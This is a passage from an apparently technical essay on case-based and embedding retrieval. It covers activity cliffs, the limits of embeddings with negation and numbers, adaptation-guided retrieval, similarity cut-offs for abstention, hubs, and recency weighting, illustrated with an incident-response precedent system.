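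Hu and colleagues also retrained the models with a penalty that counted errors on cliff molecules more heavily. On one dataset, this reduced the extra error on cliffs by up to 30% and the overall error by 9.7%. In *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026) used contrastive training to push similar molecules with different potencies apart. The training separated molecules by potency for the protein whose embeddings they plotted, but it did not clearly improve potency predictions across the 30 MoleculeACE datasets. An embedding that appears to separate the known exceptions can therefore still be a poor guide to new cases.

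Predicting where small changes matter is easier than predicting which change will matter. *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (Cuccarese, 2026) analysed 25 million pairs of molecules that differ at a single position, covering 50 proteins. Its model identified the most cliff-prone position on a molecule at the first attempt 53% of the time, against 27% for random guessing. Its predictions of which kind of change would have the largest effect had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with the real effects, and a model trained on shuffled data reached 0.20. On unfamiliar molecules the correlation fell to −0.31, so the predicted ranking tended to be reversed. The company might likewise learn that small differences matter when moving traffic, and make engineers check the conditions each time, long before it can list them all.

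### Negations and numbers

Text embeddings are poor at capturing details that often determine the right response. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grant funding that "may be available". With "not" inserted, the sentence still had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original. A version that differed by two words but kept the positive meaning scored lower, at 0.96. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this weakness to the same cause that gives "good" and "bad" similar vectors.

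Embeddings can also miss differences in numbers. *TabEmbed* (2026) describes a test that pairs a query such as "Revenue greater than 500" with values from small to large and checks whether similarity rises once the value exceeds 500. For a standard embedding model, the correlation between similarity and meeting the condition was often close to zero. *QureRadEmbed* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) tested a model of the same family on radiology reports. Given one report and two candidates, the model picked the candidate with the matching lesion size 52.1% of the time and the one with the matching side of the body 66.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

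Chemists find cliffs in their records by dividing the difference in potency between two molecules by the distance between their structures. Dabrowski-Tumanski, Topolski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs*, point out that this ratio is the constant L in the inequality for problem-solution regularity, calculated for one pair. The company can do the same by listing the closest pairs of outages that needed different responses and reading the top fifty. If the two outages differ in spare capacity in many of these pairs, the developers should not rely on the embedding to capture that difference.

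They can also test particular facts directly. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) uses pairs of documents that differ in a negation, with one query for each document. A model passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, which happens 25% of the time by chance. An engineer could write such pairs by copying an outage record and changing only the spare capacity.

The safest remedy is a separate field with a rule that overrides any similarity score, but this works only for facts the developers already know are important. For other facts, re-ranking can help if the second model has learned to reject near-misses. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, found that a scorer that matches texts word by word improved ordinary search rankings but gave almost perfect scores to sentences whose meaning a small edit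 had reversed. A small neural network trained on the same word-by-word similarities was much better at distinguishing these sentences from the originals.

Training the embedding model itself to notice such edits has a cost. When Ralev and colleagues added sentences with negations and swapped roles, such as "the man bit the dog" for "the dog bit the man", search quality on other subjects fell by 8–9% for three small models and by 40% for a larger one. Prabhu and colleagues had a better experience because they needed a model for radiology only. A language model extracted the facts stated in each report, and a fixed formula then scored how well two reports agreed. For lesions of sizes a and b, the agreement is

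1 − 2 × |a − b| / max(a, b),

so 10 mm and 12 mm score 0.67, while 10 mm and 30 mm score −0.33. After training on such scores, the model picked the right conclusion for a set of chest X-ray findings as its first choice 12.4% of the time on one test set, up from 5.7%. On CT scans the figure rose from 31.4% to 42.9%. A company with one kind of record can reasonably accept a model that is worse at everything else, provided that tonight's outage really is of that kind.

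Some researchers have proposed deleting cliffs to make their data smoother. *Optimizing skin sensitization prediction across activity cliffs* warns against this, for much the same reason that the company should not delete outages that conflict with their neighbours.

### One symptom with several causes

Sometimes the description doesn't contain the difference, so no model could find it, as with the bare alert "Requests rejected at one site". If, as before, releases cause 50% of such outages, failing network links cause 30% and overloading clients cause 20%, then always undoing the latest change is right half the time.

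Two quick checks can improve on that. Suppose that a new version went out in the past hour in 90% of outages caused by a release and, by coincidence, in 10% of the others. Suppose also that one client's load jumped in 90% of outages caused by a client and in 10% of the others, and that the two signs are independent once the cause is fixed. Then the best rule improves as follows:

| What the engineer knows | Best rule | Right response |
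|---|---|---|
| The alert | Undo the latest change | 50% |
| Also, whether there was a recent release | Undo it if there was; otherwise move traffic | 72% |
| Also, whether one client's load jumped | Undo a recent release if there is one; otherwise block a client whose load jumped, or move traffic if none did | 85.5% |

The order of the checks matters in an emergency. Checking client load alone would raise the figure only from 50% to 63%, so the engineer should check for a release first. A system can learn which check to recommend first from past records if they show what each check found, including checks that found nothing. It can then recommend a check before it recommends a response.

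The August outage had both signs, a recent release and a client sending a heavy load. With these numbers, a release causes 68% of such outages and a client causes 27%, so undoing the release was a sensible first step even though it failed. If undoing a faulty release always works, that failure raised the probability that the client was to blame from 27% to 86%. A quick, reversible response can reveal the missing fact when nobody can find it in advance.

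In the records, this failure looks much like a cliff, since very close neighbours have different right responses. To tell the two apart, the developers can give an experienced engineer the descriptions of two neighbouring cases, without the outcomes, and ask what she would do in each. If she chooses correctly, the deciding fact is in the text and the search is overlooking it. If she can't choose, or asks a question, the descriptions are missing something, and any question she asks is probably about the missing fact.

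The way chemists describe molecules can create the same problem. Two molecules can have the same atoms and bonds but different arrangements in space, like a left and a right hand. The common two-dimensional fingerprints, which list a molecule's substructures, put such pairs at distance zero even if only one of them is potent. For MoleculeACE, van Tilborg and colleagues removed compounds with different written structures but identical fingerprints, about a tenth of the data on average, because public databases often record the spatial arrangement inconsistently. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a company that dropped all its conflicting duplicates would lose its best evidence of what its records leave out.

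### Surface likeness and structural likeness

The report of a payment service outage may use almost the same words as reports of earlier outages there, even though the mechanism is different. Suppose the service recovered from a brief fault ten minutes ago, but thousands of clients are now repeating their failed requests at once and overloading it. The most useful precedent might be a login system outage from two years earlier, described in very different words. Clients overloaded that system in the same way after a power cut, and engineers made them wait for random intervals before retrying.

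People also have trouble retrieving past cases that have a similar solution but a different subject. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could use rays to destroy a stomach tumour, when rays strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue they passed through. One answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants had first read about a general who could not send his whole army down one mined road to a fortress, so he sent small groups down many roads. About 10% of people find the answer without a story. About three quarters found it with the story and a hint that it might help, but only about 30% did with the story alone, even though they had just read it.

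In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (1993), Dedre Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus compared the stories people remember with the stories they judge to be good guides. Participants read a set of stories and, about a week later, read new ones and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. In one original story, a hawk gives a hunter some of her feathers for his arrows, and he promises never to shoot at her again. One new version had another bird and another hunter but a different chain of events. Another had the same chain of events between two warring countries, with guidance computers in place of feathers. People recalled the original a little over half the time when the characters matched, and about one time in eight when only the chain of events did. Yet when they judged which pairs supported a sound inference from one story to the other, they preferred those with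 the same chain of events, so they had mostly remembered stories they considered poor guides.

A search system would clearly be useful here, because an engineer who is shown the login outage will probably recognise why it matters. But a general embedding model is trained largely on shared topics and wording, so it tends to retrieve the kind of case she would have remembered anyway.

The search test BRIGHT measures this weakness. Weller and colleagues describe one of its tasks, in which the query is a programming puzzle and the right results are other puzzles that use the same technique, even if their stories differ. Hongjin Su and colleagues, who introduced BRIGHT in 2024, scored systems from 0 to 100 by how near the top they placed the right documents. A leading embedding model that scored 59.0 on a standard collection of search tasks scored 18.3 on BRIGHT. In 2025 ReasonIR, an embedding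 model trained on questions that need reasoning, reached 29.9, or 36.9 with a re-ranking model. DIVER, which also has a language model expand the question before searching, reached 41.6 later that year, and other systems have since scored higher. Much of the progress has come from reasoning before and after the search. This is consistent with Wikum and colleagues' finding that it is difficult to train embedding models for new BRIGHT questions.

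The company can check for this failure by removing the names of services, sites and teams from its records and searching again. If the neighbours change a lot and neighbour agreement rises, the names were making unrelated outages look similar. The company can also ask engineers for groups of outages that had the same mechanism in different services, and check how often a search for one outage returns others from its group.

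One remedy is to store a short, general account of each outage's mechanism, such as "clients repeat failed requests together, so the overload outlasts the original fault", and to search on that account as well as on the symptoms. Gick and Holyoak reported in 1983 that people used an analogy better after comparing two stories with the same structure, so an account that draws on several outages may work better than one written for a single outage. For tonight's outage, though, the mechanism is still a guess. A language model can propose three or four possible mechanisms and search for each. The results show engineers what to check, but they are not a diagnosis, because nobody has tested the proposed mechanisms.

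### When a more distant case is easier to adapt

A past case can have the right kind of response and still be little help if adapting it to the new situation takes too much work. For this reason, Barry Smyth and Mark Keane questioned the assumption that the most similar case is the best one to reuse. In *Adaptation-Guided Retrieval* (1998), they proposed ranking cases by how easily the system can adapt them. Their program, Déjà Vu, designed control software for steel-mill machinery by modifying earlier designs.

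The method needs a list of the adaptations that the system or its users can make. Each entry states which difference between two problems it can bridge and how much effort it takes. Retrieval then proceeds in four steps:

1. The system compares the new problem with a stored case and lists the differences that matter for the solution.
2. For each difference, it looks for an adaptation that can bridge it.
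3. If it finds none for some difference, it rejects the case, however similar the case is otherwise.
4. It adds up the effort for each remaining case and returns the one with the lowest total.

Suppose tonight's faulty release of the payment service also converted its database to a new format. The engineer has two candidates:

| | Last month's payment outage | Last year's search outage |
|---|---|---|
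| Features shared with tonight, out of five | Four | Two |
| What engineers did | Undid the release | Switched off the new feature and kept the release |
| What differs | That release had not changed the database | Different service, different site, different traffic |
| Work needed to adapt the response | Convert the data back and test it: 90 minutes | Find the matching setting and change the site name: 4 minutes |

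Ordinary similarity picks the payment outage. Adaptation-guided retrieval picks the search outage, because its three differences are easy to bridge and the payment outage's single difference is not. In Smyth and Keane's experiments with Déjà Vu, their method found cases that were easier to adapt than those found by ordinary similarity, which saved more time than the more complicated search added.

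The method depends on good knowledge of adaptation, but Leake observed that developers often turned to cases because they lacked that knowledge. A steel mill's control software is a favourable example because it has a limited set of parts that engineers understand thoroughly. Most hospitals could not write down what it would take to adapt one patient's treatment to another patient.

A rough version is feasible, however. The system can retrieve fifty candidates by similarity, and a language model or a simple checklist can estimate what would have to change in each one. The company can check the estimates against its logs, which show how long engineers took between opening a precedent and acting on it. The logs also reveal the problem. If neighbour agreement is high but engineers regularly spend an hour reworking the precedent or abandon it, the system is finding the right kind of response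 in a form that people can't easily use.

### How people judge whether a past case applies

People consider more than similarity when deciding whether a precedent applies. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) studied this in *RiskLens*, using a system that recommends past AI incidents to people assessing the risks of a new AI product. Twenty-one graduate students and researchers with AI experience each picked or invented a product, sketched how they would assess its risks, examined the recommended incidents and revised the sketch.

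Participants asked whether the product handled data and interacted with users in the way that had led to the failure. They also wanted to know who might be harmed, which country's law applied, and which safeguards were already in place. One participant said that an incident about missing consent would not really apply to a company that had already obtained consent. Participants preferred incidents with a concrete account of what had gone wrong. The researchers noted that experts and novices need different cases, since an expert learns nothing new from a basic example.

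The system originally compared products and incidents on eight attributes, such as type of technology and field of use, together with text similarity. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred its recommendations to those from text similarity alone in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% for products collected after the training data. For a digital wallet called Fryda, text similarity alone suggested a dispute over the images used to train Adobe's image generator. The system instead suggested an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could read other people's private conversations. Character AI is a different kind of business, but a wallet's makers should also worry about leaks of private data.

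After the study, the researchers added 13 attributes based on the participants' comments, and GPT-4o judged the new version better than text similarity in 91.4% of comparisons. The increase is hard to interpret because the researchers had used the same comments to revise the judging criteria. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the model, so the two probably rate relevance in similar ways. One of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o's choice in 86% of 50 sampled comparisons, which is reassuring, though the check was not independent.

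The model's learned weights also conflict with what the participants stressed. A match in deployment setting, such as both being web applications, added 0.839 to the model's raw score, while a match in safeguards added 0.206 and a match in country added 0.087. A sum of weights cannot represent the participant's remark about consent, because a safeguard that blocks the failure should rule the incident out, whatever else matches. Tang and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that recording a safeguard does not show whether it would interrupt that particular failure. They also point out that a rejected incident can be useful, because working out why it doesn't apply shows which safeguard the product depends on.

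This suggests that an outage system should separate the conditions a response requires from the features that merely make two outages alike. Moving traffic requires the other site to have spare capacity, so the system should check that it does. The name of the affected service may help find a similar past outage, but it seldom determines whether the response will work.

### Whether a better description restores the regularity

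Defenders of case-based methods can reply that all of these are failures of description. If two problems need different responses, something about them must differ, and a description that included it would place them further apart. Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues provide evidence for this view. They took 1,924 compounds tested against a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19 and counted the cliffs among pairs with at least 90% similarity. For the same compounds and potencies, one common molecular fingerprint gave 142 cliff pairs, a learned embedding gave 752, and another common fingerprint gave 7,903.

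A lower count of cliffs does not always mean a better description, because a measure that rates few molecules as similar will find few cliffs and few useful neighbours. A fairer test is whether cliffs are rarer among the most similar pairs than among pairs in general. Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues scored this, with 0 meaning no rarer. The best of their 15 combinations of description and distance scored 0.077 on the virus protein, 0.030 on a protein involved in blood clotting and 0.014 on a dopamine receptor in the brain. Scores for the other descriptions fell in the same order, so the researchers attribute the decline to the proteins. Better descriptions help, but some problems remain rough under every description tried so far.

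In principle, adding detail to the case descriptions can always ensure that similar problems have similar solutions, since the descriptions could include the right response itself. But nobody could use such a description, because the right response is what the engineer is trying to find. In practice, added detail helps only if someone can establish it before choosing a response, at an acceptable cost. A hospital can record allergies, and an outage system can record spare capacity. But a surgeon may learn how far a tumour has spread only during the operation, and two patients with identical records may respond differently to the same drug for reasons that medicine cannot yet measure.

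Some disagreement also comes from the people who decide. The two panels of the Czech Constitutional Court that reached conflicting rulings on DNA samples had enough facts, so more detailed records would not have made their rulings agree.

Finally, the company can add only a handful of deciding facts to its outage descriptions, because more detailed descriptions leave each outage with fewer close neighbours. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible combinations, so several thousand records would average only a few per combination, and many combinations would have none. The list of mismatched pairs shows which facts would settle the most disagreements. Where outages still look alike until somebody tries something, it is most useful to retrieve what earlier engineers tried, in what order, and what each attempt ruled out.

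## New and changed situations, and when to return no precedent

Suppose the company starts sending its payments through a new supplier, and the supplier's system fails for the first time. No stored outage involves this supplier, but the search still returns five precedents because it always returns the nearest k cases, however dissimilar they are. The engineer sees five old outages with similarities of about 0.84 and has no way to tell that none of them applies.

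The system therefore needs a rule for *abstention*, meaning it returns no precedent when none is close or reliable enough. The simplest rule is a fixed cut-off, such as showing nothing with a similarity score below 0.8. A round number is a poor choice because a score of 0.8 can correspond to almost any degree of similarity between cases.

### Why a score does not show how remote a case is

*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six common embedding models on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with one model and 0.189 with another. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher, while a cosine cut-off of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with the strictest model and 84.5% with the loosest. All six models ranked the pairs about equally well, so a developer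 who checks only the ranking won't notice this difference.

The same thing happens in semantic caches, which store a language model's answers and reuse them for similar questions. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) reports that two randomly chosen questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 to 0.76 with one embedding model and about 0 with another. A cut-off of 0.55 was workable for the second model but would accept practically every pair under the first. A company that changes its embedding model therefore has to set its cut-off again.

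Scores also depend on the subject, and *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) recommends setting a separate threshold for each combination of model and subject. If payment alerts all follow one template, two unrelated payment outages may score higher than two nearly identical network outages that different teams wrote up. Even within one subject, a single threshold may not separate good matches from bad ones. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) summarises earlier findings from the vCache system that the scores of right and wrong matches overlapped heavily and that the best threshold varied from one stored answer to the next.

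Distances also bunch together when vectors have many coordinates. Take two random vectors whose d coordinates are independent draws from the standard bell curve. Their squared distance is a sum of d independent terms, so its mean grows in proportion to d but its standard deviation only in proportion to √d. With 2 coordinates, the standard deviation is as large as the mean. With 1,000 it is about 4.5% of the mean, so nearly all vectors are about equally far apart. In 1999 Kevin Beyer and colleagues proved a general version. If the ratio

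variance of the distance / (average distance)²

falls to zero as the number of coordinates grows, the farthest vector ends up hardly further away than the nearest.

Trained embeddings avoid the worst of this bunching of distances because their coordinates are far from independent. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025) took five standard search collections and, for each query, divided the distance to the farthest vector by the distance to the nearest. The smallest ratio in each collection was between 1.9 and 2.6. Some contrast therefore remains even for these queries, but any distance cut-off has to fall within that narrow range. They also proved that adding a large enough distance penalty to cases that fail a filter, such as "same service", keeps the search meaningful even when the plain distances have bunched together.

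Some cases also turn up for far more queries than others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call such points *hubs*. They drew 10,000 random points and counted how often each one appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others. The counts were fairly even in 3 dimensions, but in 100 dimensions a few points appeared in a great many lists of neighbours and others appeared in few or none. Across 50 real datasets, the rank correlation between the number of dimensions and the lopsidedness of the counts was 0.62. Points near the centre of the data tend to become hubs because they are fairly close to everything.

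*HypRAG* (2026) gives an extreme example from a test with 100,000 passages and 6,980 queries. Ten results per query make 69,800 places, so at least 30% of the passages must go unretrieved. One way of combining word vectors into a passage vector left 97.45% unretrieved, so about 2,550 passages filled all the places, an average of 27 each.

In the outage system, a long report that mentions every service could become a hub. The developers can run 1,000 old queries with five results each and count how often each case appears. In a case base of 5,000, the average is one appearance, so a case that appears 80 times is worth checking. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists eleven methods for reducing hubs, several of which lower a case's score if it is similar to queries in general. Radovanović and colleagues also note that hubs do not arise when a search returns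 every case within a distance limit instead of a fixed number, which is another reason to use a cut-off.

### Setting the cut-off

To find out what a score means in their own system, the developers can hold out some old outages, use each as a query and record whether the nearest case's response was right. Suppose 500 held-out outages give these results:

| Similarity of the nearest case | Queries | Retrieved response was right |
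|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 140 (70%) |
| Below 0.8 | 200 | 60 (30%) |

If the system answers every query, it is right 58% of the time. If it abstains below 0.8, it answers 60% of the queries and is right on 77% of those. If it abstains below 0.9, it answers only one query in five and is right on 90% of those.

The best choice depends on what mistakes cost. If a precedent is right with probability p, a right one saves v minutes and a wrong one wastes c minutes, showing it is worthwhile when

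p × v > (1 − p) × c.

Suppose a right precedent saves 20 minutes and a wrong one wastes 10. In the middle band, showing the precedent saves 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 minutes on average. In the lowest band, it wastes 1 minute on average, so the cut-off should be 0.8. If a wrong precedent wastes an hour, perhaps because the engineer blocks an innocent customer, showing precedents in the middle band wastes 4 minutes on average and the cut-off should be 0.9.

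These percentages are uncertain. For example, if 90 out of 100 are right, the 95% confidence interval is about 82% to 95%. The cut-off that did best on these 500 outages will also look slightly better than it is, so the developers should check it on other outages, preferably more recent ones.

They also have to decide what counts as right. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache in the style of vCache, which limits how often a reused answer differs from a new answer from the language model. Between 62% and 92% of the reused answers were wrong, because the model's new answers were wrong about as often. Similarly, a cut-off that the company sets by agreement with recorded decisions only limits how often recommendations depart from past practice.

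The developers can fit a curve that turns each score into a probability instead of using bands. Tacheny fitted rising curves that translated each model's cosine into the human rating scale. Among pairs accepted at a cut-off of 0.8, the share that people also rated at least 0.8 ranged from 29% to 73% across the models before the translation and from 79% to 86% after it. The curves did not carry over to two collections that people had rated under different instructions, and Tacheny warns that a translated score is not the probability that a reused answer is correct. To get that probability, the company would have to fit the curve to its own record of right and wrong precedents. A rising curve doesn't change the ranking, so it can't fix a model that scores many wrong cases above right ones.

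### Looking beyond the top score

*The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) tested how well the top score predicts whether a search has found anything relevant, using 11 search methods and 28 datasets. It measured the chance that a successful search receives a higher confidence value than a failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. On BRIGHT, whose questions require reasoning, the top score reached only 0.52 to 0.61 across all methods. The gap between the first score and the kth was a better predictor. For example, a first result scoring 0.85 probably matches if the other scores are around 0.6, but it doesn't stand out if they are around 0.84.

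The researchers then gave a language model the first five documents for each BRIGHT question, and it answered 63.5% of the questions correctly. It got only 65.8% right when it answered just the tenth of questions with the highest top scores, but 74.1% when it answered just the tenth with the largest gap.

This signal can mislead a company with many repeated outages. If undoing a release fixed 200 similar outages, the first 25 results may all be excellent and have nearly equal scores, so the gap is small even though the search succeeded. The gap works best where only a few stored items can be right. Where good precedents are plentiful, the developers could test the gap between the nearest and hundredth-nearest cases, or check whether the neighbours' responses agree.

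Borderline scores may also justify a slower check. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) reports that a loose fixed cut-off served a wrong stored answer on 11% to 34% of requests in its benchmarks. People who checked the labels found that some answers marked wrong were acceptable, so the true rates are lower. The researchers had a small model check each borderline match before the cache used it. After they trained the model on borderline examples from each dataset, the cache did better than with a fixed cut-off at all 18 settings they tested. In the outage example, this check would apply to the 200 queries that score between 0.8 and 0.9, where three precedents in ten are wrong.

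### Unfamiliar problems and neighbours that disagree

Low similarity to every stored case suggests that a problem is new. Poovendran, Stocco and Bushnell (2026), in *AIBL*, tested this with messages from 20 online discussion groups. They stored 2,000 messages from 16 groups, then presented 200 from the other four, which included groups on medicine and cars. The system flagged a message as unfamiliar if its highest similarity to any stored message was below 0.5, and it flagged 88.5% of the 200.

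The result is hard to judge because the paper does not report what share of familiar messages the same rule would flag. That share could be high, since in the study of cache policies, which used a model of the same family, the typical question's best match scored only 0.55, just above this cut-off.

Their test on credit-card fraud did measure false alarms. The system stored 10,000 normal transactions and flagged any new one whose best similarity to them was below 0.87, a threshold the researchers chose on separate data. It caught 78 of 100 frauds and wrongly flagged 2 of 4,900 normal transactions. The next best of the five other methods they tried caught 74 frauds with 8 false alarms. But frauds made up 2% of the test and only 0.17% of the full dataset. At the real rate, the system would catch about 134 frauds and raise about 41 false alarms per 100,000 transactions, so roughly a quarter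 of its flags would be wrong. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two false alarms.

Close neighbours can also disagree. If three of the five nearest outages needed a release undone and two needed a client blocked, the search has found the right kind of problem, but the results don't show which response to use. Agreement among remote neighbours proves little when one response is very common. If 95% of all cases have the same correct response, five cases picked at random will all agree about 77% of the time. With responses split 50%, 30% and 20%, they will all agree only about 3% of the time, so unanimity is much stronger evidence.

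The two signals work better together, and a simple statistical model can combine them with others. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) did this for questions that require several documents. When the system answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, its main error measure fell from 39.5% to 20.6%. The most informative signal differed between datasets, and on one it was the length of the question. A company should therefore find the best combination on its own cases instead of copying published weights.

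### When the right response changes

Embedding distance cannot show that the right response to a familiar problem has changed. Suppose the company rebuilt its network in September. Tonight's alert may have a similarity of 0.97 to one from May, but the response that worked in May would send traffic over a link that no longer exists.

Leake and Wilson warned that both regularities behind case-based reasoning can weaken when a system's users, tasks or surroundings change. To monitor problem-distribution regularity over any period, Wilson calculates the share of new problems for which at least one case within a chosen distance was already stored when the problem arrived. In the example above, a cut-off of 0.8 gives 60%.

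The company can track this figure each month alongside the share of close precedents that turn out to be right. If this figure falls from 60% to 45% while the share of right precedents stays at 77%, new kinds of outage are arriving and the case base needs more cases. If this figure stays at 60% but the share of right precedents drops to 60%, the outages look familiar but the old responses are failing more often, so the company should look for a change in its systems.

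Wilson's CBMatrix recommended ways of storing data for large sets of equations and predicted how fast each method would run. When a new computer made all its old predictions wrong in the same direction, the system detected the consistent errors and added a rule that adjusted old cases as they came up, for instance by raising each predicted speed by 20%. This works for a number such as speed. In an outage, the correct response may change from "move traffic" to "block the client", which a percentage can't capture, so an engineer has to review the affected cases.

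When an organisation revises a rule, it knows exactly which cases are out of date. If a delivery company raises its compensation for lost parcels from €50 to €100 on 1 April, earlier claims still show how staff decide whether a parcel is lost, but they are a bad guide to the payment. Each record should therefore include the version of the rule that applied, and the system should take the payment from the current rule. Court decisions need similar links, so that a search that finds either of the Czech Constitutional Court's conflicting rulings on DNA samples also returns the 2010 opinion that settled the conflict. Marking a record as replaced is safer than deleting it, as some developers do in an agent's memory, because people may still need to know why an earlier case ended as it did.

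### Recency and the Microsoft email incidents

When nobody announces the changes, a system can favour recent cases. In *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2024) found support for this in a year of incidents from Microsoft's email service. Engineers had assigned each of the 653 incidents to a category of root cause. Of the incidents that recurred, 93.8% did so within 20 days. One category, in which a network problem cut off the authentication service, appeared 22 times in a week.

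In the same records, 163 of the 653 incidents (25%) had a cause from a category that had not occurred before, so no stored case could have supplied it. Some of these incidents were among the most severe, such as an attack through a remote administration tool.

The researchers built a system called RCACopilot that first runs a workflow engineers have written for the type of alert, gathering logs and measurements. It embeds this information and scores each past incident b against the new incident a:

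similarity(a, b) = 1 / (1 + distance) × e^(−α |T(a) − T(b)|),

where T is the incident's date and α is 0.3. The system takes the five highest-scoring incidents, all from different categories, and asks GPT-4 which one probably has the same cause. The first option on the list is always "Unseen incident".

Suppose one past incident happened 2 days ago and lies at distance 0.6, and another happened 9 days ago and lies at distance 0.1. The paper does not state the unit of T. If it is days, the scores are

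2 days ago: 1/1.6 × e^(−0.6) = 0.34

9 days ago: 1/1.1 × e^(−2.7) = 0.06,

so the recent incident wins easily although it is much less similar. If T is in weeks, the scores are 0.57 and 0.62 and the older incident wins. Measured in days, the discount halves a score every 2.3 days and leaves 0.25% of it after 20 days, which seems severe given that some recurrences came that late. A team that borrows the formula should choose α from its own recurrence times. The absolute value also treats an incident from next week like one from last week, so anyone testing the formula on old records must remove later incidents from the search.

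RCACopilot identified the right category of cause 76.6% of the time, compared with 37.9% for GPT-4 when it was given only the alert and not the diagnostic information. RCACopilot scored 0.533 on a measure that counts every category equally, however rare, so it did worse on uncommon causes. These results come from one service, and the engineers assigned the labels themselves.

Poovendran and colleagues use a gentler discount that also rewards repeated use. In their system, the weight of a stored case depends on all the times it has been used:

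weight = Σ 1 / (time since that use)^δ.

With δ = 0.5, a case used once, 4 steps ago, has a weight of 0.5. An older case used 16, 25 and 100 steps ago has a slightly higher weight of 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.55. The system multiplies this weight by the similarity.

The best δ depended on how much the problem changed over time. Tuning led the researchers to use no discount for deciding whether mushrooms were edible, which does not change, and a δ of 0.5 for predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall. On the electricity data, the system was right 87.7% of the time, against 79.7% for a search of only the 500 most recent cases. That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because repeating the previous answer is right about 85% of the time on this dataset, as Indrė Žliobaitė showed in 2013.

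Other recent systems, including the one at Meta, check whether an old answer still holds instead of relying on its age. One cache in *Many Steps into One* stored only verified answers and discarded them when notified of a change. It served almost no outdated answers, but it could reuse a stored answer for only 13% of queries. A vCache-style cache, with its statistical safety margin removed, reused answers for about 85% of queries but gave outdated answers to 1% to 5% of queries. A court would have good reason to check whether a ruling still holds rather than give it less weight for its age, since a ruling from thirty years ago may still be the leading one.

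### Keeping weakly supported cases apart

After engineers have dealt with the new payment supplier's first failure, the company has to decide whether to add the record to the case base. A single odd event can influence later advice if the company adds it immediately, but if it is left out, the next such failure will have no precedent either.

AIBL (augmented instance-based learning), built by Poovendran and colleagues, keeps three stores of cases. It uses active cases for ordinary predictions. Cases that go unused for long enough move to a store of forgotten cases, and become active again when a similar problem comes up. The third store, surprise memory, holds cases whose similarity to every stored case is below a threshold, 0.3 by default. The system does not use a case in surprise memory for predictions until two later cases have resembled it, at which point it becomes active.

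The system normally merges a new case into an existing one if they have the same action and a similarity of at least 0.95. But if the new outcome differs from the earlier outcomes by more than two standard deviations, the system stores the case separately, because the description may be missing something that matters.

The researchers measured the effect of surprise memory in two simulations in which a new and better option appeared partway through:

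| Version of the system | Accuracy after the new option appeared, first simulation | Second simulation |
|---|---|---|
| No surprise memory | 84.4% | 50.7% |
| Surprise memory, with promotion after two matches | 75.3% | 48.5% |
| Surprise memory, without promotion | 7.2% | 22.7% |

Holding cases back in a store lowered accuracy in both simulations, and when cases had no way to leave the store, the system never learned to use the new option. The store is meant to guard against misleading one-off cases, but the simulations had none, so they measure the accuracy lost by using it and not its benefit.

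The rule of two matches would suit some of Microsoft's incidents better than others. A category that recurs 22 times in a week would become active almost at once. But the full-disk incidents and the attacks through the remote tool each occurred only twice in the year, so if each matched only its own kind, neither would become active. An outage system could let engineers promote a case as soon as they confirm its cause, and should make stored surprises searchable from the first day.

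### When the system has nothing to recommend

Abstaining also discards good precedents. With the cut-off at 0.8, the company's system withholds 60 right answers, 21% of those it could have given. *SieveVL* (2026) found a small loss of this kind in a system that retrieves images to help a model answer questions. The images usually helped, raising accuracy from 55.0% to 59.0% in one comparison. Discarding those with low scores reduced computation but lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 57.9%, so even the low-scoring images had helped slightly on average.

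People will probably also stop consulting a system that usually has nothing for them, and they may then miss the precedents that would have helped. The abstentions fall mostly on new kinds of incident, which Chen and colleagues found harder to analyse, so an empty screen leaves the engineer alone at the worst moment. The system can offer something useful in each situation:

| What the search finds | What the engineer could see |
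|---|---|
| Close cases that agree | The response and the cases behind it |
| Close cases that disagree | The competing responses and the check that would tell them apart |
| A close case from before a relevant change | The old response, with the date and nature of the change |
| No close case | A plain statement that nothing similar is on record, the standard checks for this service and the person to call |

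For new incidents, RCACopilot still runs general checks, such as inspecting what the program's threads are doing, and its language model suggests a new category with an explanation. In one case it suggested "I/O Bottleneck" for an incident that engineers later labelled "DiskFull". The label was not quite right, but it pointed to the right part of the system.

The remote cases can stay available behind a link, with a note of what differs, for an engineer who wants ideas. The message should read "no close precedent found" rather than "this has never happened", because the records may be incomplete or the search may have missed a case. The company should also keep a list of the queries for which the system returned no precedent. If engineers resolved eight of them in the same way, the company should write those cases up properly first.

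## Showing precedents to a human decision maker

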